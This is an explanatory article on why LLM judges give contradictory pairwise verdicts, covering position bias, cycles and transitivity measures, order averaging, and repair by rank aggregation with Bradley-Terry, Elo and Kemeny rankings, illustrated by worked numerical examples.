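# Repairing inconsistent LLM judge verdicts with rank aggregation and consistency training

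## What does it mean for an LLM judge to contradict itself?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates texts, usually the output of other language models, in place of a human grader. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in such judges, distinguishes three forms of the task. A pointwise judge scores each text on its own, a listwise judge puts a whole list in order, and a pairwise judge reads two texts, typically answers to the same question, and says which is better. Ma, Liu and colleagues note in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) that researchers often choose the pairwise form because earlier studies suggest that models agree more closely with people when they compare texts than when they score them.

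Scores can always be put in order, but pairwise comparisons can contradict each other. A model can pick answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. It can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with all the verdicts in either case, so anyone who needs a ranking has to decide how to resolve the conflict.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists the main uses of LLM judges as ranking model outputs, training reward models (which supply the signal when developers train a language model on preferences) and filling public leaderboards. Ma and colleagues in effect built a small leaderboard by having two judges compare research proposals from four systems on 100 topics, pair by pair, and converting the verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adds that judges also supervise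 models during alignment, retrieval and reasoning. A judge can also choose which answer to show when a system drafts several for one question.

### Hard and soft verdicts

A hard verdict names a winner or a tie. A soft verdict is the probability the judge gives to one answer being better, such as 0.8 for A over B. Hard verdicts lose information because a win at 0.51 looks the same as a win at 0.99. Yagubyan's experiment shows how much hard verdicts can hide. Two older OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, with the answers in random order. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the average gap was only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. They still kept naming winners in the comparisons, and on average 13.6% of the trials went against the majority verdict for that question.

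One way to get a soft verdict is to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words when it states its choice. Another is to use a typed decision model, a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each allowed option and writes no text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models as judges and found effects that hard verdicts would have hidden. In four of the bias tests, one of which swapped the answers, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts without changing its verdict.

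However, the probabilities can mislead if they are read too early. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines the common shortcut of taking them from the first word of the judge's reply. Three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs. Across the 924 such pairs, the shortcut's result flipped with the order of the answers 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge finished writing. Estimates of position bias (a tendency to favour the first or second answer because of its position) that rely on first-word probabilities are therefore best read as upper bounds.

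### Three properties and how to measure them

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out three properties that a sound judge should have, with a measure for each. It also proposes REPAIR, a method for training judges to have these properties.

Swap consistency means that the judge prefers the same answer whichever of the two comes first. Liu and colleagues call it commutativity. If F(x, y) is the answer the judge picks when x comes first and y second, the measure is the share of pairs for which F(x, y) = F(y, x). N answers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A judge that picks at random scores 50% on average, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

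A judge is negation invariant if it reverses its verdict when asked which answer is worse instead of which is better. Liu and colleagues asked judges which of two summaries had better coherence, then which had worse coherence, and counted how often the replies were opposite. Chance is again 50%. On news summaries, two 2024 judges, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-chat-v2, scored 48.9% and 84.9%, so Llama-3-8B did no better than chance.

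Transitivity means that if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It can be tested with a graph in which each answer is a point and each verdict is an arrow from winner to loser. The verdicts are transitive exactly when the graph has no cycle, which is a path of arrows that leads back to where it started. Liu and colleagues draw up to 1,000 random subsets of K answers and report the share that contain no cycle.

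If the judge has compared every pair, checking every set of three is enough to detect whether a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Larger subsets are still useful because they make the test stricter, and because real data often lack some comparisons, so a cycle of four may contain no cycle of three.

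The test gets much stricter as K grows. A judge that tosses a coin for every pair of K answers is equally likely to produce any of 2^(K(K − 1)/2) patterns, and only K! of them (K factorial, the number of ways to order K things) are free of cycles.

| Answers (K) | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
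| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |

*Aligning with Logic* gives the number of patterns as 2 to the power K, which must be a slip, since five answers would then have only 32 patterns, fewer than their 120 possible rankings. A transitivity score means little unless K is known. A score of 80% is barely better than coin tossing for sets of three answers, but far better for sets of five.

### The fixed-order trap

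Another weakness of transitivity as a measure is that a judge can score perfectly without reading the answers. For example, a judge might always pick the answer shown first. If five answers are numbered 1 to 5 and the judge sees each pair once, with the lower number first, answer 1 wins all its comparisons, answer 2 loses only to answer 1, and so on. The judge scores 100% on transitivity because its verdicts form a consistent ranking, but that ranking is just the order in which the answers were numbered.

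The algorithm that Liu and colleagues give for building the arrow diagram queries pairs in this way, once each and in listing order. This can make a judge look more consistent than it is. On summary coherence, with K = 5, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 95.1 on transitivity, among the best of the ten judges. But its swap consistency was 59.9, which means that about four in ten verdicts depended on which summary came first.

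*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) used similar measures on multiple-choice questions and computed transitivity separately for comparisons in listing order and those in reverse order. Within each half the order is fixed, so a judge that always picks the first option would get a perfect transitivity score in both. GPT-4o scored 89.1 on transitivity but only 67.1 on swap consistency. Random verdicts score 59.4 on this version of transitivity and about 50 on swap consistency.

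Randomizing the order of the answers in each pair prevents a judge that always picks the first one from looking perfectly transitive. Its verdicts become coin tosses, and its transitivity score for five answers drops from 100% to 11.7%. If the order isn't randomized, a transitivity score needs a swap consistency score alongside it.

A judge is coherent if its verdicts are both swap-consistent and transitive, so that they fit a single ranking that doesn't depend on the order in which the answers are listed. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly coherent as long as no two answers have the same length, but it may disagree with people about most pairs. Coherence is therefore separate from human agreement, the degree to which verdicts or rankings match those of people. Measuring human agreement requires human labels, while coherence benchmarks such as SAGE can work without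 them.

### A running example

Suppose a judge compares four answers, A, B, C and D, and produces the soft verdicts below. Each number is the judge's probability that the row's answer is better than the column's, averaged over both presentation orders.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |

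Averaging over both orders prevents the order of the answers from changing a verdict. The 0.8 for A over B, for example, might be the average of 0.9 with A first and 0.7 with A second. But the judge still contradicts itself, because it prefers A to B (0.8), B to C (0.7) and C to A (0.6), which is a cycle. D loses to all three, so it is not part of any cycle. Of the four possible sets of three answers, only A, B and C form a cycle, so the transitivity score is 75% for sets of three and 0% for the full set of four.

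The three preferences in the cycle look equally strong when recorded as hard verdicts, and reversing any one of them would break the cycle. The soft verdicts show that the preference for C over A is the weakest.

A cycle like this makes rankings unreliable on leaderboards that compare every system with one fixed baseline. In the example, using A as the baseline gives the order C, A, B, D. Using B gives A, B, C, D, and using C gives B, C, A, D. A, B or C can therefore come first, depending on the baseline. *Prompt Perturbation* cites earlier work showing that intransitive verdicts made the rankings of AlpacaEval, a widely used fixed-baseline benchmark, depend on the choice of baseline.

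Noise is one source of cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may also produce them by switching between several rankings, each free of contradictions, from one question to the next. If it follows the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time and C, A, B the rest, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of cases. Social choice theorists have long known that voters with consistent preferences can produce a cyclic majority in the same way. A mixture of rankings cannot explain every cycle, however. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so under any mixture the three probabilities add up to at most 2. In the running example they add up to 2.1, slightly above that limit.

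### How often judges of 2026 contradict themselves

Much of the research on position bias used models from 2023 and 2024, and judges have changed a good deal since. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare each pair of research proposals in both orders. Depending on the criterion, the verdict stayed the same in 83.2 to 92.2% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.3 to 88.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both judges were least consistent when assessing the proposals' significance.

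These figures probably overstate the effect of order. They count a move from a win to a tie as a change, and they include verdicts that would have changed anyway if the judge had seen the same prompt twice. To isolate the effect of order, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt a second time and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. For five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, swapping the order changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond that baseline, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two OpenAI judges from 2024. Repetition alone changed about 2 to 9 in 100 of the newer judges' verdicts on the same questions, so for some of them chance now matters at least as much as position.

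The improvement is uneven. All eight typed decision models in that study showed position bias, which reached 24 in 100 for one of them. Small open models also still change their verdicts often. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with one to eight billion parameters each. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32 to 50% of their verdicts on JudgeBench, a benchmark with reference verdicts, and 17 to 38% on answers from MT-Bench, an older set of chat questions. When the researchers repeated 100 of the prompts in the same order, no verdicts changed, so the changes were not due to chance.

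Judges also differ in which position they favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary was shown second in 794 of them and whichever was shown first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and favoured the second position much less strongly.

Judges contradict themselves most often when the two answers are of similar quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small and mid-sized judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini had a swap consistency of 0.66 on the quarter of pairs closest in the teachers' ranking and 0.96 on the quarter furthest apart. The other five judges showed the same pattern, and so did all six on a set of student essays. This is what one would expect if position has a small effect that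 can change the outcome only when the verdict was already close. The JudgeBench results from Shaik and colleagues also fit this explanation. On pairs where swapping changed the verdict, their judges had matched the reference 47 to 51% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 60 to 69% on the other pairs.

Cycles follow the same rule. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they have long been known to be common among nearly equal alternatives. The chance levels above explain why, since a quarter of triples will form a cycle if the three answers are so close that each verdict is a coin toss.

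Some of these apparent failures of transitivity may not be real. When Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie whenever swapping changed the verdict, strict cycles almost disappeared, at 0.0% of triples for every judge on both sets of texts. In most of the remaining failures, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This milder pattern made up between 3.6 and 29.3% of triples. A judge with a consistent ranking would also produce it if it could only tell answers apart when the gap between them was large enough. Gemma-3-4B showed the pattern most often, and it also changed its verdict most often when the texts swapped places.

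## What does averaging over both orders fix, and what does it leave?

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the two soft verdicts. This is called order averaging, or calibration in some papers. It needs no training or human labels, but it doubles the number of queries, so comparing every pair of four answers takes twelve queries instead of six.

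### Why the bias cancels

The method is easiest to follow in log-odds. A probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose that answer x is better than answer y by a quality difference d, and that the judge adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. (If it favours the second answer, b is negative.) Its log-odds for x over y are then

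- d + b when x comes first, and
- d − b when x comes second.

Averaging the results from the two orders gives d, so the position bias cancels. Half their difference is b, so the same two queries also measure the bias. *BayesJudge* proves this for judges that can also declare a tie, and adds that a single order reveals only the sum d + b. One query therefore can't show whether the first answer is strong or the judge favors whichever answer comes first.

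In practice researchers usually average the probabilities instead. This always gives the same winner, because two probabilities average more than one half exactly when their log-odds average more than zero. But it pulls the result towards one half, and the pull grows with the bias. With d = 0.5, an unbiased judge would give x a probability of 0.62:

| Bias b | x first | x second | Mean probability |
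|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

This does little harm if only the winner matters. It does more harm if someone uses the averages to decide which preference in a cycle is weakest and the bias differs from pair to pair. A pair with a quality difference of 0.3 and no bias averages 0.57, so it looks more decisive than the pair above, which has a larger quality difference (d = 0.5) but a bias of b = 2. The distortion is small in the running example, where the judge's probability for A over B is 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.80, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.82.

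Averaging log-odds has its own weakness, as it depends heavily on probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a judge gives x 0.99 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the log-odds average corresponds to 0.77. If the first number is 0.9999 instead, the result rises to 0.97, even though few judges are likely to be reliable to the fourth decimal place. The mean probability is about 0.55 in both cases.

### Hard verdicts turn contradictions into ties

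A hard verdict shows only whether the log-odds are above or below zero. When the bias is larger than the quality difference, the judge picks the same position in both orders, so the two verdicts contradict each other and are commonly recorded as a tie.

This rule can create a new incoherence, the milder pattern that Brocai and Becker found. Suppose A, B and C have qualities 1.2, 0.6 and 0, and the judge has a position bias of 1. A and B differ by 0.6, as do B and C, which is less than the bias, so both pairs tie. A and C differ by 1.2, so A wins in both orders. A therefore ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. Averaging the same judge's soft verdicts avoids the problem. It gives 0.62 for A over B, 0.62 for B over C and 0.73 for A over C, which fits the ranking A, B, C.

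Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, define two kinds of violation. A tie violation is the pattern above. A circular violation occurs when x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Their baseline judged each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the outcomes differed, and most of the violations they found came from ties. Their alternative, which is order averaging with a tie option, adds the probabilities from both orders for each outcome (x wins, y wins, tie) and picks the outcome with the largest total.

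The table shows the share of four-answer sets with at least one violation and the share of pairs where the judge matched human-checked labels.

| Judge | Violations, tie rule | Violations, summed probabilities | Match, tie rule | Match, summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
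| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

The gains in matching labels are harder to interpret than the drop in violations. A tie counts as wrong when the label names a winner, so a method that declares fewer ties would match more labels even if it picked the extra winners at random.

A fairer test gives half a point for a tie, so that guessing brings no advantage on average. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, scored judges this way on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, they compared two methods, one that took a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts, and one that combined the probabilities from both orders and then took a verdict. Combining the probabilities first raised accuracy from 56.7 to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5 to 78.1%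 on MT-Bench. The two methods give the same result when the orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the two orders gave different verdicts. On those pairs, the judge tended to be more confident when it picked the better answer, so its probabilities still held useful information.

Forcing a winner on such pairs also made the judge overconfident. On RewardBench, its mean squared error, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Reporting an average instead of a winner gave about the same accuracy, with an error of 0.207 to 0.222 depending on the order of the steps.

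All of this requires verdicts that express uncertainty, and reasoning tends to make them more certain. When GPT-4o explained itself before comparing two RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation of its verdicts fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge is almost certain of one answer in one order and of the other answer when the order is reversed, its average is close to one half, which is hardly better than a tie. Summing probabilities can still help such judges. *TrustJudge* reports that violations fell from 44.6% to 11.4% of four-answer sets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model.

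### Both orders or a random order?

Asking the judge once per question, with the answer order randomized, takes half as many calls as asking in both orders. Over many questions, the position bias averages out of a system's win rate, but each verdict is still biased.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared averaging over both orders with using a random order on AlpacaEval instructions. They chose four sets of three models, some far apart in quality and some close, and checked for each instruction whether the judge's three soft verdicts were transitive. They treated averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, asking in both orders produced 17 to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than a random order, with the smallest reduction for the three closely matched models. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, asking in both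 orders slightly increased the number of non-transitive cases.

The earlier example with qualities 1.2, 0.6 and 0 suggests why. With hard verdicts and a random order, the judge's choices between A and B and between B and C depend on chance, and a quarter of the time they form a cycle with A over C. Using both orders and the tie rule makes a cycle impossible, but the tie violation then occurs every time. Swapping therefore increases the number of failures if tie violations are counted.

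GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved much like this imaginary judge. Swapping the order changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Its soft verdicts clustered near 0 and 1 when the order was random, but around 0.5, inside the tie band, after averaging over both orders. The share of non-transitive cases was 21 to 23% with the tie band and 0.3 to 2% without it, so most of these cases were due to ties.

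The low figure without the tie band doesn't mean GPT-3.5-Turbo is a good judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that once position bias has cancelled out, other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determine the verdict in close comparisons.

The same effects are much weaker in leaderboards, which average over many instructions. When the researchers used both orders, they found no cycle in the overall win rates of 20 models. When they drew one verdict per comparison in a random order, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. This contrast probably overstates the value of swapping the order, because the first design used four calls per comparison and the second used one, so some of the improvement would have come from averaging out noise.

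Some cycles have nothing to do with position. On 217 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's three preferences among the closely matched models all stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and one of these sets still formed a cycle. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, supplied a checklist and allowed ties, 10 of 181 cases were non-transitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause of non-transitivity. That seems right, but one case in 217 is weak evidence that the other causes matter much. Non-transitivity was much more common on the other instructions (67 cases), but this doesn't show that position bias caused it there, because order-dependent verdicts and cycles are both most common among answers of similar quality.

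The cycle in the running example is of this kind, since it remains after averaging over both orders. If each answer had a single quality score, the log-odds for A over C would be the sum of those for A over B and B over C, 1.39 + 0.85, which gives a probability of 0.90. The judge's probability is 0.4, and asking again in both orders would not remove the difference.

### Does the judge agree more with people?

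Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, measured how order averaging affects agreement with human ratings. They ranked news summaries (News Room and SummEval) and short stories (HANNA) using PairS, their method for ranking texts by sorting, with and without order averaging, and compared the rankings with human ratings of coherence. The numbers are rank correlations times 100, averaged over ten runs.

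| Judge | News Room | SummEval | HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 → 57.7 | 25.6 → 32.9 | 33.0 → 34.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 38.9 → 40.5 | 15.6 → 16.2 | 29.2 → 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.2 → 56.7 | 36.8 → 38.5 | 37.6 → 37.8 |

Agreement rose in all nine cases after averaging over both orders, which takes twice as many queries. Mistral 7B's gain of 7.3 points on SummEval was an outlier, and the other gains were between 0.2 and 2.5 points. The smaller gains on HANNA could easily be noise, because single runs without averaging varied by two to three points there. Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's small gains to overconfidence, since its probabilities were heavily skewed.

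These judges are now outdated, but *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, using the tie rule rather than averaged probabilities. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points. This gain was statistically significant only before correction for the number of tests.

The tie rule changes a verdict only by turning a named winner into a tie, and Soumik counts a tie as correct only if the human label is also a tie. Apart from random variation between calls, the whole gain must therefore come from pairs that people had called ties. On a benchmark where every pair has a clear winner, the same rule can only lower the score, so whether it helps depends on how often people see no difference between the answers.

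Averaging over both orders doesn't remove a preference for something in the answer itself, because that preference moves with the answer when the two swap places. In the simple model, a preference for a certain format adds s to the log-odds in both orders, so the average is d + s. In Soumik's results, when two answers had the same content but only one used markdown formatting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing the formatted answer was 0.76 higher than its rate of choosing the plain one, after averaging over positions. For GPT-4o the gap was 0.10. Two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on a sample of these pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

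### When could an estimate replace the second query?

Some newer judges still show position bias, so the second query remains useful. Soumik calls the bias negligible because it was at most 0.04 for all five judges, but the test used pairs of identical answers. A judge can easily recognise these as ties and still favour one position when the answers differ. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the bias on real MT-Bench answers, as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins for one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Soumik also tested, scored 0.125. Of three newer reasoning judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.038, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored at least 0.05. A judge could even score zero while being biased on individual pairs, if it favoured the first answer on some and the second on others.

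Another option is to measure the position bias on a sample of pairs judged in both orders, then judge the remaining pairs once and subtract the bias. *BayesJudge* estimates each judge's position bias from human labels and LLM verdicts in both orders, along with how much better one answer is, how likely a tie is, and what errors each human rater tends to make. It needs only hard verdicts, because it pools the evidence about each judge over many pairs.

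On SummEval, all three judges favoured the summary shown second. In the simple model, b was about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries were equally good and ties were not allowed, these judges would pick the second one about 55%, 76% and 99% of the time, respectively.

With such an estimate, one soft verdict is enough in principle. If Claude Haiku 4.5 gives the first summary log-odds of −3.7, subtracting the estimate of −4.7 leaves a quality difference of 1.0 in its favour. A hard verdict can't be corrected this way. When this judge picks the second summary, we learn almost nothing except that the first isn't better by more than 4.7.

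The bias estimate must also fit the task and the prompt. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in 273 of the 329 SummEval pairs where its verdict depended on order. But in Yagubyan's experiment the same model favoured the first answer, which won most of the trials on 21 of 29 questions. Subtracting the bias measured on one of these tasks from verdicts on the other would have made the problem worse.

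The bias also isn't always the same within a task. If it were, and the judge's verdicts were not random, the judge would favor the same position in every order-dependent pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes close to this, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's order-dependent pairs split 68 to 38, so a single number describes its bias poorly.

The size of the estimate can be wrong too. *BayesJudge* simulated a judge with a bias of 2.0 on the paper's scale, and the estimate settled at 1.40. Subtracting it would leave enough bias for the judge to choose the first of two equal answers 77% of the time. The estimate had the right sign, but subtracting it would be a poor substitute for a second query.

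On SummEval, modelling the bias raised the average probability that the model gave to unseen labels by about 14% compared with assuming no bias. Those labels include the LLM judge's own verdicts, however, so this gain is not a measure of human agreement. Adding LLM verdicts to the human labels raised the model's accuracy in predicting expert raters' labels from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers' labels from 68.9% to 42.3%.

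A compromise is to estimate only the direction of the bias and run the second query only when the judge picks the position it favours. If a judge favours the second answer but picks the first, the simple model implies that it would pick the same answer after a swap, so that verdict doesn't need checking. For GPT-4o-mini on SummEval, this method could save roughly a third of the second queries and miss 27 of the 300 pairs on which the judge chose the same position twice. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it would miss only one such pair but save very few queries, because this judge rarely picks the first summary.

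Shaik and colleagues are exploring a more direct approach, which is to predict from a judge's internal activations during the first query whether swapping the answers would change its verdict. A reliable predictor would identify the pairs that need a second query, but only for judges whose activations are accessible.

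## How does fitting one ranking to all comparisons remove contradictions?

Averaging over both orders leaves a cycle in the running example, because the judge still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Rank aggregation removes the cycle by giving each answer a single score, choosing the scores that fit all the verdicts as closely as possible, and ranking the answers by score. Numbers always have an order, so the ranking can't contain a cycle. It must therefore contradict some of the verdicts, and aggregation methods differ mainly in which ones they overrule.

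### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives answer i a score s(i) and sets the chance that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(j) − s(i))).

The log-odds of a win are therefore the difference between the two scores. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences matter, so the lowest score can be set to zero. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) credits the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, with Bradley and Terry later arriving at it independently.

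Fitting the model means finding the scores that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of W(i, j) × ln P(i beats j) over all pairs in both directions. Here W(i, j) is the number of times i beat j. With soft verdicts, Xu and colleagues add up the probabilities instead, so a verdict of 0.8 for A over B counts as 0.8 of a win for A and 0.2 of a win for B. At the maximum, each answer's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number.

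In the running example, hard verdicts give A, B and C two wins each and D none, so they can't separate the first three. Soft verdicts can, because the rows of the table add up to 2.1 wins for A, 1.7 for B, 1.6 for C and 0.6 for D.

No formula turns these totals into scores directly, but a short loop does. The log-likelihood is concave, which means that it has no false peaks on which a search could get stuck. Zermelo's algorithm works with strengths r(i) = e^(s(i)). It starts with every strength at 1 and repeatedly replaces each one with

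r(i) = W(i) / (sum over j of n(i, j) / (r(i) + r(j))),

where W(i) is the answer's total number of wins and n(i, j) is the number of times the judge compared i with j. For A, the first round gives 2.1 / (3 × 0.5) = 1.40. The other strengths become 1.13, 1.07 and 0.40. Further rounds pull them apart until they settle, and their logarithms, measured from D, are then 1.74 for A, 1.29 for B, 1.18 for C and 0 for D. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives a faster version of the loop and proves that it reaches the same maximum.

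| Pair | Judge | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| A over D | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B over D | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| C over D | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The model reverses one verdict, the judge's weakest preference in the cycle, by raising A's probability of beating C from 0.40 to 0.64. It also lowers A's probability of beating B from 0.80 to 0.61 and B's probability of beating C from 0.70 to 0.53. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairs. The probabilities for comparisons with D, which is not part of the cycle, change by less than 0.07.

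Hard verdicts also cause a problem when an answer loses all its comparisons, as D did. Lowering D's score always improves the fit, so the score falls toward minus infinity. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) cites Ford's 1957 proof that a unique finite fit exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. The paper also proposes a way to adjust the win counts so that this condition always holds. Soft verdicts usually meet the condition without adjustment, since even 0.1 of a win over A links D to the top. A judge that reports probabilities very close to 0 or 1 still causes a milder version of the problem, in which the scores are finite but very far apart.

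### When is the model worth fitting?

In a round robin, where the judge compares every answer with every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of the win totals. If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third answer, and a more than even chance against B itself. A's expected win total is therefore higher, and in the fitted model each answer's expected total equals its actual total. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes this as a familiar result. Counting wins is enough to get the order from a round robin, but the fitted scores also show how far apart the answers are.

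The model is more useful when comparisons are missing. If the judge never compares B with D, the average win rates become 0.70 for A, 0.53 for C, 0.45 for B and 0.20 for D. C now ranks above B, but only because B was not compared with D, an easy opponent. The Bradley-Terry fit accounts for the opponents' strength and gives 1.69 for A, 1.21 for B, 1.13 for C and 0 for D, the same order as before.

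This only works as far as single scores describe the judge. Suppose instead that the missing comparison is A against B. Both answers have then faced the same two opponents, C and D, and B has 1.5 wins to A's 1.3, so the model ranks B first. Leaving out a pair would not change the order if the judge had no cycles, even among its soft verdicts, but with a cyclic judge the winner can depend on which comparisons were run.

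### Win-loss rate, Elo and Kemeny ranking

In REPAIR, Liu and colleagues use a simpler method, the win-loss rate, which is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of comparisons. It orders answers the same way as the average win rate, so it also ranks C above B when the comparison of B and D is missing. It ignores indirect evidence. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat D, the win-loss rate puts A first and D last but leaves B and C tied at zero.

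Ignoring indirect evidence can also be an advantage. If the judge has only found that A beats B and that A beats C, we don't know how B compares with C, and the win-loss rate leaves them tied. Liu and colleagues object that Bradley-Terry would give B and C slightly different scores. That seems doubtful, since swapping B and C leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood gives no reason to score them differently. A small gap would have to come from the fitting software.

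Elo ratings do separate B and C. The Elo system processes comparisons one at a time. After each one, the winner takes K × (1 − E) points from the loser, where E is the winner's chance of winning according to the earlier ratings and K is a fixed step, often 32. If A beats B and then C, C ends up slightly ahead of B, because A's rating had already risen and C therefore lost fewer points. If A plays C first, B ends up ahead.

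The weakness is clearer when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C start with equal ratings and the verdicts arrive as A over B, B over C and C over A. With K = 32, C finishes 0.8 points above its starting rating, B 0.7 above and A 1.5 below. If the same three verdicts arrive as B over C, C over A and A over B, A finishes first and B last. Giving later results more weight makes sense for chess players, because their strength changes and recent games are better evidence of it. The quality of a fixed set of answers doesn't change, so the order in which a program reads the verdicts carries no information about it.

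Elo-scale scores can also come from a Bradley-Terry model, which is unaffected by the order of the comparisons. Xu and colleagues fit this model and multiply its scores by about 174 to convert them. In the running example, this puts A roughly 300 points ahead of D.

A Kemeny ranking is an order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. With hard verdicts, the running example has three such rankings: A, B, C, D; B, C, A, D; and C, A, B, D. Each contradicts one verdict. A weighted version counts each contradiction by its margin, the gap between the two answers' probabilities. The first ranking contradicts C over A, which has a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The other two contradict verdicts with margins of 0.6 and 0.4, so the weighted version selects the first ranking, which is also the Bradley-Terry order.

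The two methods can disagree even when the verdicts contain no cycle. Suppose a judge prefers A to B at 0.55, A to C at 0.55 and B to C at 0.95. These verdicts all fit the ranking A, B, C, which is therefore the Kemeny ranking. But the win totals are 1.10 for A, 1.40 for B and 0.50 for C, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first, even though the judge preferred A to B. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that a Kemeny ranking always starts with an answer that beats all the others, if there is one. Ranking by totals, known as the Borda count, only guarantees that such an answer finishes above one that loses to all the others.

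Which result is better depends on how far the probabilities can be trusted. If 0.95 really means that B is far better than C, it is relevant evidence about B. If the judge is badly calibrated, only the direction of each verdict may be reliable, which favours Kemeny.

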